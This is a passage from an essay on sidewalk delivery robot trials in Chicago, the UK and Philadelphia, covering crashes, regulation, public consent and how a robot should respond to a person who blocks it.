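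The petition is weaker evidence than the alderman's survey of what share of people opposed the robots, because people who liked them had no way to say so. It is better evidence of what was going wrong, since people described particular encounters. Neither method reaches people who use the ward's pavements but live elsewhere, such as window cleaners and couriers, who may spend more hours on a street than anyone who lives there.

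### Broken glass and a blocked pavement

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in the West Town neighbourhood. Two days later a Coco robot broke another shelter. Nobody was hurt. The companies had to pay for the repairs, and Mayor Brandon Johnson said the trial was "serving its purpose" by revealing what needed to improve.

The two crashes had different causes. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed to detect the glass at once. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that winter dirt makes glass easier to detect and a rainstorm can wash that dirt off. Serve then programmed its robots to slow down near shelters. In Coco's case the glass was also hard to detect, but a remote operator had chosen to drive through the shelter to get round a post. Coco has since told its operators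 never to drive through a shelter, even if the way looks clear.

A pedestrian could have told Coco this in advance, because people stand and wait in shelters. The problem with clean glass after rain is much harder to foresee. A trial on a public street is a reasonable way to discover problems like the glass, but a poor way to discover ones that a pedestrian could have pointed out.

On 31 August a runner filmed several Coco robots crowded together on a pavement. The company apologised and blamed a "deployment error" that had made them all reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Limits on each robot's behaviour would not necessarily prevent this, because three robots that would each leave 90 centimetres clear alone could still block the pavement together. A permit therefore also needs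 to limit how many robots may be in one place.

The trial ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. That default favours the bystanders, who don't have to win a vote to get the robots removed. The council will need to answer both halves of the commissioner's original question. Kashani says every robot trip saves a car trip, but couriers would have carried some of those meals by bicycle or on foot. The companies know which restaurants and customers they serve, so the city could compare those orders with similar ones delivered by human couriers. It could also station observers on the pavement to measure the inconvenience.

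### Robots without a rule in the United Kingdom

Delivery robots have operated commercially in Britain since 2018 without a law written for them. The Highways Act 1835 bans carriages from pavements. Starship says its robots are "certainly not carriages" and that the Act's drafters did not have grocery robots in mind. The second point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the Act permits the robots. The walking charity Living Streets (2026) pointed out in a letter to the transport secretary that UK law doesn't define a personal delivery device. In April 2026 Lord Hendy, a transport minister, confirmed that delivery robots had no specific legislation, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026).

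Operators rely on arrangements with councils instead. A Starship representative told a House of Commons committee, "We never operate anywhere that the council doesn't want us." The company also has an advisory panel that includes blind people and wheelchair users. On 7 July 2026 Simon Lightwood, answering for the Department for Transport, said the robots operate in partnership with the relevant local authority. Living Streets disagrees, and its letter describes at least one deployment that a council had not been told about beforehand.

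These accounts could be true of different companies. Even so, a council's partnership is weak permission while nobody knows whether the council has the power to refuse. After robots appeared on Gloucester Road in Bristol, members of the House of Lords debated amendments in March 2026 to give councils that power (Parallel Parliament, *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill*, 2026). Lightwood said in April that the bill contained powers for local leaders to control where such vehicles go.

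The government's main plan is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it included in its programme for Parliament in May 2026. The bill would let ministers temporarily suspend or change a law so that approved companies can run a trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. Each trial would have a time limit, and officials could pause or stop it. Ministers could then make the change permanent if the evidence showed it was safe and effective, according to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026). On 7 September the chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready in 2027, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) listed delivery robots as a possible use. As of 6 November, the change in the law was expected but had not yet happened, according to Warnes (2026), in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*.

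Lightwood made two promises to bystanders in his answers. On 7 July he said that local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial and would shape how it ran. On 15 July he said that no permanent regulations would come into force without detailed public consultation, and that a key part of the trials would be to understand their effect on pedestrians, especially the most vulnerable. He did not promise public consultation before the trials themselves. In September the government also told ministers that public consultations are not always required, which makes his promise of consultation easier to drop but does not cancel it.

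### The call for a ban

In October, Living Streets called for robots to be banned from pavements. It cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said delivery robots should not be there, and about four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and people with limited mobility. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) notes that the charity did not give the poll's sample size or dates.

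If the sample was representative, even 1,000 people would put the true figure within about three percentage points of 60%. The wording matters more than sampling error, because Zeng and colleagues asked about a single meeting with a robot, while YouGov asked whether robots belong on pavements at all. Somebody could easily tolerate one robot and still answer no to YouGov's question.

Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, replied that it is easy to list fears on paper but that robots on the street "blend in". His company was about to start deliveries with Coco's robots at Canary Wharf in London. He is right that people's fears may fade after they meet a few robots. But robots also appear to blend in when pedestrians quietly make room for them, so we can't tell from his observation whether the 60% have changed their minds.

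Living Streets published a video of a Starship robot colliding with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accused the charity of "selectively editing" the video and claimed that Green had moved into the robot's path. Green replied that the robot was at a dropped kerb, where the pavement slopes down to the road, and said of dropped kerbs, "I don't have the luxury of not using them".

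The robot's planner should include the norm that Green identified in reply, whatever the full video shows about who moved first. A wheelchair user may have only one place to cross, whereas someone on foot can step off the kerb almost anywhere. So a robot should stay clear of a dropped kerb until nobody is approaching it, even if the robot got there first. The robots' own need for dropped kerbs is a reason for them to wait their turn rather than have equal priority.

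Starship has had far better access to the people writing the rules than someone like Green. Warnes describes a lobbying campaign that lasted several years and included back-to-back meetings between the company and senior officials. Companies are entitled to argue for a law, and they know things about their robots that officials need to hear. But if ministers meet the operators for years and consult pedestrians only at the end, the trial will probably measure what the operators think matters.

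### An arrest in Philadelphia

Some people refuse in person. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, had spent months standing in front of Uber Eats robots whenever she met one in central Philadelphia. On 14 October 2026, she was leaving a flu-jab appointment when she stood in the way of another. Police asked her to let it finish its delivery. She refused repeatedly, and they arrested her for disorderly conduct, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026).

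Marvin was protesting against companies that replace human couriers to increase their profits. She regards standing on a pavement to make that point as free speech, which the First Amendment to the US constitution protects. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she faced one count of disorderly conduct and planned to dispute it in court. At the end of the month she was still saying that she would do it again, according to the headline of *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026). The charge concerns her conduct, not the robot's rights, so even a conviction might not settle whether a pedestrian has to make room for a robot.

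Earlier in the year, after people in Philadelphia had sat on one robot and kicked another, the robots' maker, Avride, said that some people "test" robots in a new area, for example by stepping in front of them. The company called this "a known and expected phase", according to Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas*. It added that the vandalism had not affected its plans to expand.

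Marvin was not getting used to the technology, though that may well be true of most people who step in front of a robot. The robots had been on the streets for seven months and were no longer new. A company that attributes every obstruction to curiosity cannot notice when someone is objecting.

She also had few other ways to object. In May another Philadelphia resident, worried about children and older people after an incident with one of the robots, called around to find out which agency tracks complaints but could not find out, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. No federal agency tracks them. In Pennsylvania the job should fall to PennDOT, but her experience suggested that this was not obvious. The city could not have withdrawn the robots' permission, because the state had given it.

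### What a robot should do when somebody blocks it

A robot's camera shows only that a person is standing in the way. She may be curious, looking at her phone, playing, or refusing to let it through. How long she stays is useful evidence. Suppose that nine in ten people who stop in front of a robot are curious and one in ten objects to it. Suppose also that 2% of the curious and 80% of the objectors are still there after a minute. The odds that somebody still there is objecting are then

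(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 4.4,

or about 82%. These figures are invented, but real ones would probably point the same way, since few people have a reason to stand in front of a robot for a minute.

The robot does not need to be sure why she is blocking it. It should stop well short of her, and it may try once to go around her if there is plenty of room. If she steps across to block it again, it should treat that as a refusal and not edge forward or keep asking her to move. It should pull in where it obstructs nobody else and tell its operator, who can speak to her and find out whether she needs help, wants to complain or simply objects. If she objects, the robot should turn back or take another street, and the customer gets either a refund or a late coffee.

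The operator should call the police if somebody is damaging the robot or is in danger. A person standing still meets neither condition, and a late meal doesn't justify having her arrested. In Philadelphia, someone had reported "criminal mischief", so the officers who arrived may have expected to find something worse.

The best objection to this policy is that it gives every passer-by a veto. One person could stop a service that an elected government has allowed, and the customer waiting for the meal may be unable to leave home. Teenagers would also learn that they can send robots away for fun. If a few people made deliveries impossible every day, the operator could fairly ask the city to step in.

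But if the robot turns back, the operator loses one trip and keeps its permission. Marvin could delay only the robot in front of her, and a human courier who met a protester would probably walk round the block too. The operator can also find out how serious the problem is by honestly counting how often it happens. If 3 people in 10,000 encounters block a robot on purpose, the operator can easily absorb the loss, but if 300 do, it should tell whoever issued the permit what it has learned about the street.

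The robot should keep these encounters out of its training data on how to pass people. A model trained on them might get better at slipping past somebody who is trying to stop it. It might also learn to avoid the streets where people protest, which would look considerate but would hide the objection from the company. Marvin's complaint is about couriers' jobs, so no change in driving would satisfy her, and only the people who decide whether the robots should be there can answer her.

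### Can a neighbourhood consent for its members?

In *Delivery Robots*, Living Streets asks for "genuine public consent". Individual consent is impossible on a busy pavement, so the obvious substitute is a collective decision by the people who share it. Cities already use such decisions for café tables, roadworks and street markets, all of which take space from people who were never asked individually.

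A collective decision comes closest to consent when people can refuse before the robots arrive, their refusal keeps the robots out, and they can change their minds later. Residents of Chicago's 1st Ward had all three for the expansion. People in Philadelphia had almost none, although their state legislature had voted for the law. A statewide vote can make the robots legal, but a legislator from a rural district has little reason to think about a 1.8-metre pavement in the city centre.

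Even a local majority can't consent to everything. Suppose the survey had been reversed, with 83.7% of residents in favour. The remaining 16.3% could still include every wheelchair user in the ward. The majority would have agreed to small delays for themselves and much larger burdens for other people. A vote in favour should therefore allow robots only within limits, such as a minimum clear width, that protect the people with most to lose. A council needs advice from disabled residents when it sets those limits, as Toronto had from its accessibility committee. Officials in Glendale, California, want accessibility standards alongside insurance and limits in crowded areas, according to MyJoyOnline.

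A vote against the robots needs less protection than a vote for them, but it also has downsides. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, asks people who want no robots whether they accept that the same burrito will arrive in a car. If it does, pedestrians will have one less obstacle but some additional traffic, which is more dangerous. Some people who can't carry shopping may also lose a cheap delivery option. These are good reasons for residents to think twice, but the residents should weigh the robots against the cars themselves.

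### Trials before rules

Regulators who write rules before a trial have to guess what will be dangerous, so they may ban something harmless or, as with clean glass, overlook a danger. The British government argues that uncertainty about what is legal and the cost of approval can stop companies from testing at all. If every city waited for evidence from elsewhere, no city would have any. Toronto's ban kept the 200 robots that one company had planned away from its pedestrians, but it also left the city without evidence of how its residents would have responded to them.

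MacGregor and Young, by contrast, want research to come first. They compare the robots with Uber and Lyft, which cities regulated only after the cars had added to congestion. The surveys they propose, which would use realistic scenarios, need no robots, but the large observational studies they also want on ordinary streets would need many. They also write that the robots were to blame in most of the close encounters in Arizona. The study by Gehrke and colleagues can't support that claim, because it recorded who arrived first, which does not establish fault.

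The case for trials is convincing when a trial can end in refusal. Before a trial starts, the council should publish which results would end it. The British test for making a change permanent, "safe and effective", does not clearly address a robot that annoys people without injuring them. Someone other than the operator should measure the results. Permission should also lapse on a fixed date, as it does in Chicago, because by then the company will have customers, staff and a lobbyist who want the trial to continue, while most of the people who step aside for the robot will have no one to represent them.

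The trial should also grow in stages, because starting with fifty robots exposes many people to a machine that nobody has tried there. A city can begin with five and ask for permission again before each increase. The people it asks will by then have encountered the robots, so they will know more about what they are agreeing to than anyone who answered the first survey.
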